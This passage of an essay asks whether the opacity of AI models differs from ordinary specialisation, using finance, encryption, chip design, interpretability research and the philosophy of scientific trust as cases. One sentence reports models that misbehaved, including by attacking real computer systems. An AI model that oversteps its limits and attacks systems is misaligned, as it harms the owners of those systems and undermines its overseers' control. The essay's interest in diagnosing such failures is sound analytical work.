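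Häggström thinks that Deutsch has lost touch with practical matters. He writes that even if the theory of universality is correct, people have plenty of mental shortcomings now. He argues that if being a universal explainer could save humanity from an army of robots, it would also save him from losing at chess to Magnus Carlsen. An anonymous commenter objected, correctly, that Deutsch had never argued that humanity was safe from robots. Deutsch told Harris that nothing guarantees our survival. But he also wrote that people and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense". The chess example is a good answer to that claim, because losing matters even to a player who can later work out exactly why they lost.

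### Shorter explanations

Deutsch's best reply to the 190,000 years is that nobody needs to do the sums. If the left number in the pencil-and-paper program had a thousand digits, the work would take more than 3,300 rounds of halving and doubling, but the explanation would be the same few lines. Deutsch told Pinker that even if Napoleon lost at Waterloo because an atom had gone left instead of right years earlier, that would not explain the defeat. A good explanation would mention strategy, guns and numbers of soldiers, and be short enough to teach.

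People can even understand things that they cannot compute. Deutsch told Patel that the laws of physics might contain a function whose values nobody could compute. This would prevent physicists from making some predictions, but they could still write the function into their equations and study its properties.

Rees argues in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) that a thing can be computable even if people can't grasp it. His example is the Mandelbrot set, which comes from a very simple rule. The calculation starts at 0 and repeatedly squares the result and adds a fixed number. If the fixed number is 1, the results are 1, 2, 5, 26 and keep growing without limit. If it is −1, they alternate between −1 and 0 for ever. The set contains every fixed number for which the results stay within bounds. Mathematicians use numbers with two parts, so each one can be plotted as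 a point on a plane. A computer can draw the set's intricate shape from the rule, but nobody could picture it from the rule alone.

The example mainly shows a limit of unaided imagination, since people can look at the computer's drawing and study it. But a short rule does not guarantee a short explanation of its results, so Deutsch cannot assume that everything an AI makes can be explained as neatly as multiplication. He told Scientific American in *Is Science Infinite?* that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". A supporter could say that a device which works only because of a billion unrelated details contains nothing worth understanding, but that would do little to reassure an official who had to decide whether to allow the device.

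Someone also has to learn the short explanation. Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults were in the lowest group of a literacy survey, which included people who could not add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could, except in cases such as brain damage. He thought they were held back by what they had learned so far and what they wanted to learn. He compared them with an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to take the lessons. By this standard, the things people can understand include many that they will never learn.

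If the argument is sound, people can in principle understand anything an AI makes. No financial strategy could be as incomprehensible to us as money is to Harari's horse. But many things could still be beyond us in practice, and Deutsch's view of history suggests that they could remain so for a very long time. He told Harris that people have had the capacity for science for almost all of human existence, but that their cultures kept them from using it for nearly all of that time.

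## Who understands finance, encryption and chips today

People depend on many things that they could learn to follow but never do, and they tend to overestimate how well they follow them. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on this in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They next wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. In several versions of the experiment, people rated themselves lower after trying to explain.

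Rozenblit and Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In their studies, people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms by more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Later researchers found the illusion in experts and children too. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of a toilet. You may know that the lever lets water out of the tank, but not why a rush of water empties the bowl when a slow trickle doesn't. (In many toilets, the rush fills a bend in the pipe and starts a siphon, which pulls the water out of the bowl.) One possible reason, according to the paper, is that people count things they could easily look up, or ask an AI, as things they already know.

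Plumbers understand toilets, but Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) gives an example of a process that nobody could describe in full. In a passage that digressionsimpressions quotes, Smith says that the number of people who help to supply a day labourer's possessions "exceeds all computation". The labourer's rough woollen coat requires a shepherd, a wool sorter, a dyer, a spinner and a weaver, plus the sailors who bring the dyes and the smiths who make the tools. A visitor to a pin factory, Smith's more famous example, could at least watch every step under one roof.

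The coat still gets made, and if its colour runs in the wash, the shop can probably find the dyer. A commenter on Crooked Timber argues that opacity depends on exactly this, whether the relevant experts can work out why something failed. They usually can for a broken mountain bike or a spoiled batch of milk, and the commenter calls the average person's ignorance of bikes and milk "entirely irrelevant". Tracing failures is one of four useful questions to ask about a technology:

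1. Does somebody understand each part?
2. Did people build it from a written design?
3. Can outsiders check it?
4. When it fails, can anyone trace the cause, and how fast?

The answers are all reassuring for a mountain bike. They differ between finance, encryption and chips, the usual examples of things that hardly anybody understands.

### Finance

The collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) that Harari blamed for the crisis of 2007–08 are easy to follow on a small scale. Suppose two homeowners each owe a bank $100,000, and each has a 10 percent chance of defaulting and repaying nothing. The bank pools the two loans and sells two claims on the pool. The *senior* claim gets the first $100,000 that comes in, and the *junior* claim gets whatever is left.

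The senior investor loses only if both homeowners default. If the defaults are independent, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. The junior investor loses if either homeowner defaults, and the chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent. Few investors want the junior claim, so a second bank buys the junior claims from two such pools and splits their combined payments in the same way. It sells a new senior claim on the first $100,000 that the two junior claims bring in. This new claim fails only if both junior claims fail, so its chance of failing is 0.19 × 0.19, or about 3.6 percent, compared with 19 percent for each junior claim.

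The result assumes that the defaults are independent. If a slump would make all four homeowners default together, and nothing else would make any of them default, every claim fails 10 percent of the time, which makes the first senior claim ten times as risky as it looked.

Small errors about the individual loans can matter just as much. Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and colleagues (2011), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, consider a pool of 100 mortgages of $1 million each, with a senior claim on the first $80 million. The senior investor loses only if more than 20 borrowers default. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of defaulting, this happens less than once in a thousand times. At 15 percent, it happens about 7 percent of the time, which is some eighty times as often. (The paper says that full payment would still be about 99.9 percent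 certain at 15 percent, but the correct figure is about 93.)

Real products had more layers. A mortgage-backed security is a claim on a pool of home loans. Bankers put claims on many such securities into a CDO, and claims on many CDOs into a "CDO-squared". In *Rethinking the financial network* (2009), Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, estimated how many pages an investor would have to read to understand a CDO-squared. He assumed 200 pages for each mortgage security, 150 securities in each CDO, 125 CDOs in the CDO-squared, and a 300-page prospectus for each CDO and for the CDO-squared itself. His total was 1,125,000,300 pages.

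That number is far too high, because his formula multiplies the pages of the CDO prospectuses by the pages of the mortgage securities when it should add them. With the same inputs, the count is:

one CDO: 300 + 150 × 200 = 30,300 pages

the CDO-squared: 300 + 125 × 30,300 = 3,787,800 pages

Reading 3.8 million pages at two minutes a page and eight hours a day would take 43 years instead of nearly 13,000. Even that page count may be too high, because many securities must have appeared in several CDOs, and an investor would need to read each prospectus only once. Haldane's example has about 5,000 mortgages in each security, so if the pools never overlapped, a single CDO-squared would depend on 93,750,000 mortgages, while the United States had only about 75 million owner-occupied homes.

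A hundred analysts could have read all 3.8 million pages in about five months. One investor could not practically have done this, but a large bank could have paid for it. According to Haldane, investors bought without reading the small print. He showed his audience a diagram of how these products fitted together but declined to describe it, saying it would take too long and he doubted he could.

Buyers who read every document might still have missed a rigged CDO. Arora and colleagues imagine a bank that sorts its mortgages into classes by region and credit score, and secretly knows that some classes are bad. An honest bank would spread the classes over its CDOs at random, so that no CDO got too many bad loans. A dishonest one could put just enough bad loans into a few CDOs to make them fail. Buyers can see which classes went into each CDO but don't know which classes are bad, so they have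 to look for a group of classes that appears together too often in some group of CDOs.

If 20 of 100 classes are bad, there are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ possible groups of 20. A computer that tested a billion groups a second would need about 17,000 years to test them all. Faster methods exist, but many computer scientists believe none is fast enough when the numbers are large. If they are right, no buyer could tell the rigged CDOs from honest ones, even if every transaction were public. With some choices of the numbers, buyers could not prove the tampering even after they had lost their money.

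This result depends on an unproved conjecture. Nobody knows whether a bank has ever tampered with a product this way, since the tampering would also be hard to find in historical data. In this scenario, the product is opaque only to the buyers, because the seller understands it. Arora and colleagues also found that, in their simplified setting, people could design CDOs that sellers cannot rig.

The financial system as a whole is harder to understand than any one product. Haldane describes Bank A, which buys insurance from Bank B against the failure of company C. Whether B can pay depends on the firms that owe it money, and on the firms that owe money to them. If each has 50 such partners, there may be 2,500 firms two steps away. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, the market for this insurance froze because people believed that Lehman was a party to about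 $5 trillion of it. Many of the contracts cancelled out, and the net payments came to only about $5 billion. The two parties to each contract could read it, but nobody had a list of all the contracts.

The crash of 6 May 2010 was smaller and much faster. That afternoon, in little more than half an hour, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their joint explanation on 30 September, nearly five months later.

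In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, a fund manager set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts on an index of American shares, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund's program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover long before anyone could explain the fall.

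In 2015, five years after the flash crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but economists still disagree about how much his orders mattered. They also disagree about the 2008 financial crisis. The official American inquiry reported in January 2011, more than two years after Lehman's failure, and four of its ten members refused to endorse the conclusions.

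### Encryption

Anyone who can multiply can follow a small version of RSA, an encryption method that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977. Alice wants people to be able to send her secret numbers. She picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. She publishes an instruction to cube the secret number, divide the result by 33 and send her the remainder.

Bob wants to send the number 4. He cubes it to get 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. Alice raises 31 to the seventh power, which gives 27,512,614,111, and divides that by 33. The remainder is 4.

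Cubing a number and then taking the seventh power is the same as taking the 21st power. If you list the powers of any whole number and keep the remainders after dividing by 33, the list repeats every 20 steps, so the 21st remainder is the same as the first. Alice calculates the 20 from her two primes, as (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), and chooses 7 because 3 × 7 is one more than 20. If she told people to take the fifth power instead of cubing, the method would fail because 5 divides 20. The numbers 1 and 4 would both give a remainder of 1, so she couldn't tell which one Bob had sent.

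An eavesdropper who sees 33 can easily factor it into 3 and 11, and so find the 7. This is harder with larger primes. Arora and colleagues give the example of 7,019 × 5,683, which you can multiply on paper in a minute or two to get 39,888,977. To recover the two factors by trial division, you might have to try about 750 primes. The 2,048-bit keys now in common use have 617 digits. In September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude and some idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that ordinary computers still could not break 2,048-bit keys.

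Cryptographers publish methods like this on purpose. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures a description of it, as long as the key is secret. Changing a key is easy, while replacing a method in every device is slow and expensive. Publication also lets outsiders look for weaknesses before anyone relies on the method. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invites designs and gives researchers years to try to break them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) mentions a candidate called SIKE, which was found to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

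Surviving such attacks does not prove that a method is secure. Nobody has published a proof that factoring large numbers must be hard, or that breaking RSA requires factoring. Methods like RSA need a calculation that is easy to do but hard to undo without a secret shortcut. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that people have found only a handful of suitable problems, and that too few people have studied even the old ones to be certain that no good attacks remain to be found. Cryptographers can therefore explain exactly how RSA works, but they cannot rule out that someone will find a way to break it.

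AI systems began to find such weaknesses in 2026. HAWK was a candidate at NIST for a digital signature, which proves who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break RSA if anyone built a large enough one. It had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The supervising researcher was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on matters such as how to keep track of ideas.

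HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. A symmetry of the grid is a way of moving it exactly onto itself. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of hidden symmetry, but nobody knew whether one could be found in HAWK's grid until Mythos found it. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the work needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions were still impractical to break. Doubling the size of the keys could have restored the security, but small keys were a large part of HAWK's appeal. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew it.

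People could follow this attack. Green writes that it uses well-known tools and no fundamentally new mathematics, and that someone had applied them more thoroughly than anyone before. The attack was also easy to test, because the code recovers keys from the smallest version in a few hours.

Mythos's second attack took people much longer to follow. It was on AES, the standard cipher for scrambling data. The most common form of AES repeats the same operation for ten rounds. Mythos made an existing attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, though it is still far too slow for anyone to run. This took the model about a week, and two researchers at Anthropic, neither of them a cryptographer, then took nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

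Researchers could see that a third attack worked before they could fully explain it. Mythos found a way to break 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. The attack recovered keys, but in July the researchers were still trying to work out why some keys were harder to recover than others. Nothing suggested that they would be unable to understand it completely.

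TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a practical attack in the autumn on 1,024-bit RSA keys, an old size that standards bodies no longer recommend. Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, then made such signatures easier to forge and found an easier way to factor the keys, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure. By late November, rumours of larger breakthroughs were so numerous that researchers formed a group to assess them, as Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*.

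On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that each had independently found flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that the internet relies on while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's new quantum-resistant standards were not affected. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods, so outsiders currently can't follow the attacks. The companies gave no indication of how hard the attacks would be to understand if the methods were published.

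A published attack shows cryptographers what was wrong with a method. Secret attacks are worse because they can stay unknown for decades. The British read many German messages during the Second World War after breaking the Enigma cipher, and most of the world learned of it only in the 1970s. Many failures come from programming mistakes rather than the mathematics. The Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, let attackers read private data from servers for two years before anyone reported it in April 2014. Programmers then quickly traced it to a missing check on the length of a request and fixed it with a few lines of code.

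### Chips

A transistor on a chip is a switch with no moving parts. A voltage at one terminal determines whether current can flow between the other two. Four transistors make a NAND gate, a circuit with two inputs and one output, each of which is either 0 or 1. The output is 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise it is 1.

Engineers can build all of a computer's arithmetic from this one gate. To add two binary digits, a circuit must produce 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 10. The right-hand digit of the answer is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and the carried digit is 1 if both are. Five NAND gates can do this. A column in a longer sum must also add the digit carried from its right, so it needs nine gates, or 36 transistors. A simple adder for 64-digit binary numbers therefore needs 64 × 36 = 2,304 transistors, about as many as in the whole of Intel's first microprocessor in 1971.

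Other circuits store numbers and fetch instructions, such as an instruction to add two stored numbers. Software runs on these circuits. A programmer writes "total = price + tax", and a program called a compiler translates the line into instructions for the chip. The programmer needs to know what "+" does but not how NAND gates work, and the engineer can design the adder without knowing anything about tax.

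These layers are the main reason people can manage such large designs. Haldane makes the same point about finance with a story by the economist Herbert Simon about a watchmaker who succeeds by first assembling small groups of parts and then joining the groups. Haldane compares CDOs to watches made by taking one part at random from each of a thousand other watches.

Nvidia's Rubin processor for AI, which the company introduced in 2026, has 336 billion transistors. Counting them at one a second would take more than 10,000 years. But the chip contains many copies of the same circuits, and nobody draws the transistors individually. Engineers describe what each block should do in a language that looks much like programming. Software turns the description into gates and chooses where to put them and how to run the wires. No person may know why a particular gate is in one corner and not another,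 but further programs check that the finished layout still matches the engineers' description. (Some engineers have gone further and let AI invent the shapes of radio chips, with results they cannot explain.)

Engineers also have to check that the description itself is right. They simulate only a sample of cases, because there are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of 64-bit numbers to divide, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. For some circuits, they also use software to prove that the answer is always correct.

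In 1994, Intel learned how much a sample can miss. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up long series of fractions on several computers, and in June he noticed that the results disagreed. He spent months ruling out his own program and other parts of the machine before he blamed the new Pentium processor and wrote to Intel in October. Intel had already found the fault in its own tests but had not announced it.

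Tim Coe, an engineer at another company, studied the wrong answers people were posting online and worked out how the Pentium must be doing division. He used this model to find a simple division that the chip got wrong. The correct answer to 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 begins 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374.

The Pentium divided one digit at a time, much as people do in long division, and used a table to guess the next digit. Intel explained in November that five entries in the table were 0 when they should have been 2. The chip rarely reached those entries, and Intel estimated that only about one random division in nine billion went wrong. The company offered to replace the chips, at a cost of $475 million, and afterwards used mathematical proof much more to check its designs.

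Chip companies keep most of their designs secret, so outsiders usually have to check a chip by testing it, as Nicely and Coe did. Outsiders can sometimes look inside, as the engineer Ken Shirriff did in 2024 when he examined a Pentium under a microscope and found the faulty table. It was missing 16 entries, 11 of which never affected an answer. Examining a Rubin this way would be far harder because it has about a hundred thousand times as many transistors, all much smaller.

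A correctly designed chip can also go wrong if a single copy has a defect. In 2021 engineers at Facebook reported that files had been disappearing from a large data system. They traced the losses to one core of one processor, which calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of about 156. The software used such results as file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and skipped them.

### The four questions answered

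| | Finance | Encryption | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does somebody understand each part? | Yes, each contract, though sellers may know more than buyers | Yes, but nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard | Yes, layer by layer |
| Did people build it from a written design? | Each contract, but not the system as a whole | Yes, and the design is usually public | Yes, though software fills in most of the detail |
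| Can outsiders check it? | Partly, since many contracts are private and some tampering may be undetectable | Yes, but failing to find an attack does not prove that none exists | Mostly by testing, since the designs are secret |
| When it fails, can anyone trace the cause, and how fast? | Often, after months or years, and experts may still disagree | At once if someone publishes the attack, but a secret attack may go unnoticed for years | Usually, within months |

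Of the three fields, finance comes closest to being understood by nobody. Chip designers have a full description of what they are building, and the main gap in understanding encryption is a few precise mathematical questions that anyone may try to answer. Nobody designed the financial system as a whole, and in September 2008 no person or group could have said who owed what to whom. They were able to understand a debt, but they lacked information and time. With a complete list of Lehman's contracts and a few days to cancel out the matching ones, they would have found that the $5 trillion was really about $5 billion.

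## Whether the opacity of AI models differs from ordinary specialisation

In September 2008 nobody could have said who owed what to whom, but the two parties to each of Lehman's contracts could read it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks nobody can read an AI model in that way, and in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) he calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake although it is usually right.

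Amodei quotes Chris Olah, another founder of Anthropic, as saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions for training but do not choose the model's weights, much as a gardener chooses the species, waters the plant and puts up a trellis but does not decide where each leaf will grow.

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Opacity is *shallow* if it affects only the users of a system, as when a customer does not know why a bank's program refused them a credit card but the bank could find out. It is *standard* if the bank's own analysts do not know either, and *deep* if they could not possibly find out. The opacity of ordinary specialisation is shallow, because a user who asked enough people would eventually reach one who knew. In Müller's terms, Amodei claims that the opacity of AI models is at least standard.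 He does not say that it is deep, and in 2025 he was willing to bet that within five to ten years researchers would have a reliable way to diagnose problems inside models.

### The four questions for a trained model

Whether somebody understands each part of a model depends on what counts as a part. Anyone can follow a single multiplication by a weight, but for nearly all the weights in a large model, nobody can say what the weight does or what would go wrong without it. An engineer can say both about a gate on a chip, for example that it belongs to the adder and that certain sums would come out wrong if it were removed.

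People design the training of an AI model but not the result. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, compares this with ordinary software. Programmers write down what a program should do, then write source code, which a compiler translates. The developers of a neural network also write down a goal, but training turns it directly into weights, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". Researchers in Olah's field try to work backwards from the weights to something like the missing code. He expects this to be at least as hard as reconstructing the core of the Linux operating system from its compiled form, which he thinks is very difficult but perhaps not impossible.

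Outsiders can test a model with as many questions as they like. Some companies also publish their models' weights, whereas Intel did not publish the design of the Pentium. But experts learn far less from a list of weights than from a published encryption method. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, the philosopher Koskinen (2023) describes a weakness that Tom Brown and colleagues exposed in programs that identify objects. They designed a small round sticker that looks to a person like a jumble of bright colours. When the sticker appears in a photograph, the programs report a toaster, whatever else is in the picture. Testing the programs on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this.

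Tracing a failure to its cause is also hard. Brown and colleagues suggested that because the programs must give each picture a single label, they learn to look for the most striking object, and the sticker is more striking than any real object. But Koskinen notes that the reason isn't entirely clear. Companies now have more urgent failures to explain. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers have put significant work into finding out why its models misbehaved, including cases in which the models attacked real computer systems. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" at the time, which nobody can look up in a design document.

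### Algorithm, structure and run

Saying that nobody understands a model is too vague to be much help in repairing it. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three things people can know about a system. The *algorithm* is the general rule by which the system turns inputs into outputs. The *structure* is how the parts of the program carry out that rule. The *run* is what happened on one occasion, on a particular machine with particular data. People can know any one of these without knowing the others.

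Chip failures show why the distinction is useful. The Pentium's rule for division was sound, but its table had a structural fault. Facebook's engineers could find their defective processor core only by examining the run. Creel gives the example of telescopes on high-altitude balloons, where cosmic rays can change a stored 0 to a 1, an error nobody could discover by reading the program.

A tiny neural network makes the comparison with a chip clearer. To add binary digits, a chip needs a circuit whose output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. A network can do this with two intermediate numbers. If the inputs are a and b, it calculates

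first number = a + b

second number = a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative

output = first number − 2 × second number

If both inputs are 1, the intermediate numbers are 2 and 1, so the output is 0. If only one input is 1, they are 1 and 0, and the output is 1. If both inputs are 0, everything is 0.

The numbers 2, 1 and 0 record one run, and the three formulas describe the structure. The rule, "exactly one input is 1", appears in neither, but anyone can find it by checking the four possible pairs of inputs. Researchers can also record every number and print every formula in a model with billions of weights, but they mostly do not know what rule the formulas carry out. (Creel would not call even the structure fully known, because that requires understanding how the parts together produce the result.) The engineer who designed the adder started with the rule and derived the gates from it, whereas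 researchers who study a trained network have to infer a rule from the numbers, and there may be no short one.

| | Chip | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Engineers choose it before they build anything | Developers choose the rule for training, but mostly do not know the rule that training produces |
| Structure | Engineers document it layer by layer | Developers have every weight and connection on file, but know the role of few |
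| Run | A defect in one copy may go unnoticed for a long time | Researchers can record every number, but nobody can read all the training data |

Programmers had lost track of algorithms before deep learning. Creel discusses climate models, which scientists assemble over many years from separate models of the air, oceans, ice and plants. When the pieces do not fit, programmers add *kludges*, fixes that have no basis in theory but make the combined model run. Nobody may then be able to say exactly which rule the program follows. But a person wrote each line and can often say what it was for, even if it was only there to stop the program from crashing.

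### An instrument that nobody can vouch for

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that scientists depend on work they could not check, which he called *epistemic dependence*. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the others had arrived at one of its numbers. He later wrote that the trustworthiness of the members of a community is "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

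Koskinen begins her argument with this dependence. Scientists cannot repeat all of their colleagues' work, and often lack the training even to check it. So they have to trust their colleagues, which is more than relying on them. A colleague who invents data betrays the scientists who trusted them, whereas a rope that snaps does not betray the climber who relied on it. Only someone who can answer for their actions can be trustworthy in this sense. Scientists keep records and review one another's papers, so their trust is not blind, but they still have to trust the record-keepers and reviewers.

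Koskinen next considers instruments. Many biologists could not explain how their electron microscope works. She thinks this is acceptable because they can trust the engineers who designed it, who understand it and take responsibility for it.

No one can vouch for a deep network, meaning one with many layers, as engineers can vouch for a microscope. Its developers can answer for the way they trained it, but they do not fully understand how it reaches its results. Scientists therefore rely on it blindly. Koskinen concludes that philosophers who regard trust as necessary in science cannot yet explain why such reliance is acceptable, though she does not conclude that scientists should stop.

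Creel describes what could go wrong at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Its detectors record about 600 million collisions a second, and computers discard all but about 100 of them. Physicists have considered using a deep learning network to choose which to keep, a prospect some called a nightmare. If the network discarded the traces of an unknown particle, no later reviewer would find them in the data.

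One possible solution is to treat the scientist and the network as a single agent. The philosopher Andy Clark holds that a familiar notebook can become part of its owner's mind, and people do not check their own memories step by step either. Koskinen replies that a scientist who uses an ordinary instrument without thinking about it can still explain it or ask its designer to, but nobody can explain the network. Her argument applies when the network's output is itself the evidence. She accepts that opacity is harmless if the network only suggests an idea that people then establish by other means.

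### AlphaFold and the missing expert

AlphaFold produces evidence of this kind. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment is slow and expensive, and by 2020 the main public archive contained about 170,000. AlphaFold2, a network that Google DeepMind published in 2021, predicts the shape from the chain. Its database now has more than 200 million predictions, over a thousand times as many, so almost all of them are for proteins whose shape has not been found by experiment. Biologists often use the predictions without testing them, and nobody has extracted a general principle of folding from the network.

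Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, uses AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen's argument. Ortmann argues that scientists who depend on an opaque system need evidence that it is reliable for the task, and they need trustworthy researchers to have tested it properly, but nobody has to understand its internals. AlphaFold2 had a good test of this kind in 2020, when the organisers of a regular contest gave it dozens of proteins whose shapes experimenters had found but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and a score of about 90 is roughly as accurate as an experimental result.

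I think this is a good answer to Koskinen's step about instruments, as far as it goes.

People can trust a test's organisers instead of the AI model's maker, because the organisers understand the test and can take responsibility for it. An inspector who puts known weights on a shop's scales can vouch for the scales without knowing what is inside them.

The reply works less well outside the conditions of the test. A high score on proteins similar to known ones is weak evidence of accuracy on very different proteins, and the programs that wrongly reported toasters had done well on ordinary photographs. A general-purpose language model has no single task to be tested on. If it designed a new kind of financial contract, there would be no archive of right answers to check the design against. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, partly agrees with Koskinen, holding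 that the principles that entitle scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically new.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, objects to the idea that people can take full responsibility only for what they fully understand. Parents do not understand how a three-year-old's brain works, but they commonly have to answer for the damage the child does. This shows that people can be liable for something they don't understand, but not that they can vouch for its results. The parents' promise to pay for mistakes would not be a good reason to trust the child's reading of a thermometer.

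Peters also points out that researchers do not fully understand their own thinking. If full understanding were necessary, they could not take responsibility even for their own conclusions, which is absurd. Koskinen anticipated part of this. She says scientists must justify a claim in public, and that the justification does not depend on what happened in anyone's head. August Kekulé said the ring shape of the benzene molecule came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained which compounds benzene could form.

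Peters answers that researchers often make up their reasons afterwards, and that software can produce similar explanations for a network. But a reason thought of afterwards can still be good, as Kekulé's was. A list of the inputs that most influenced a network describes, at best, how it reached its answer, not whether the answer is true.

Peters is more convincing about what makes science trustworthy in practice. Scientific communities have never been able to inspect their members' brains, so they rely on training, reporting rules and attempts to repeat results. Developers could similarly publish their design decisions and let independent auditors test their systems. Peters admits that developers have not yet agreed on a framework for this. He also warns that if nobody can take responsibility for an opaque system, the companies that build it have an excuse.

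Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, takes a more radical position. She sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way to get at it.

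Astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they know the laws that govern its orbit, but AlphaFold's predictions do not follow from any principle that biologists know. Zakharova suggests that the network contains a principle of protein folding, which science as a whole may know although no scientist does. She relies on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that something can be scientific knowledge if it can be put into words, if science has ways of filtering out errors in it, and if it can serve as a basis for further work.

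The predictions meet these conditions well, but it is much less clear that the hidden principle does. Nobody has put it into words, and people can use it only by running the network. Zakharova assumes for the sake of argument that the principle exists, and sets aside the possibility that AlphaFold relies on shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins fold. She also has no evidence that people can't follow the principle, as opposed to not having followed it yet.

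It seems simpler to weaken the second claim, so that thorough testing can support a prediction when no known theory does. Zakharova replies that this shows only that AlphaFold is reliable, which she had assumed from the start. She compares it to knowing that one lottery ticket in a million wins, which does not tell you whether yours will. Her point about the word "knowledge" is fair, but biologists may need only reliability. Her position also does little for anyone who wants an explanation. Even if finance as a field counted as knowing why a contract was safe, Harari's regulator would be no better off if no banker knew. Zakharova herself says that strongly opaque scientific knowledge would be "without any obvious precedent".

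### Drugs, plants and human experts

Doctors have long used drugs without knowing how they work. Bayer began to sell aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until 1971, when John Vane showed that it stops the body from making certain substances involved in pain and fever. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder since the middle of the twentieth century and still do not know exactly why it works. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should therefore not reject accurate AI systems merely because they cannot explain them.

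In 1950 no doctor or chemist in the world knew how aspirin worked, so patients' reliance on it went beyond ordinary specialisation. AI models are therefore not the first technology that people have depended on without anyone understanding it. However, chemists knew the structure of the aspirin molecule, which has only 21 atoms, but did not understand the human body, which they had not made. Aspirin also does much the same thing in each patient, so doctors could learn its effects from experience. A drug trial tests the same molecule that doctors will prescribe next year for the same complaint.

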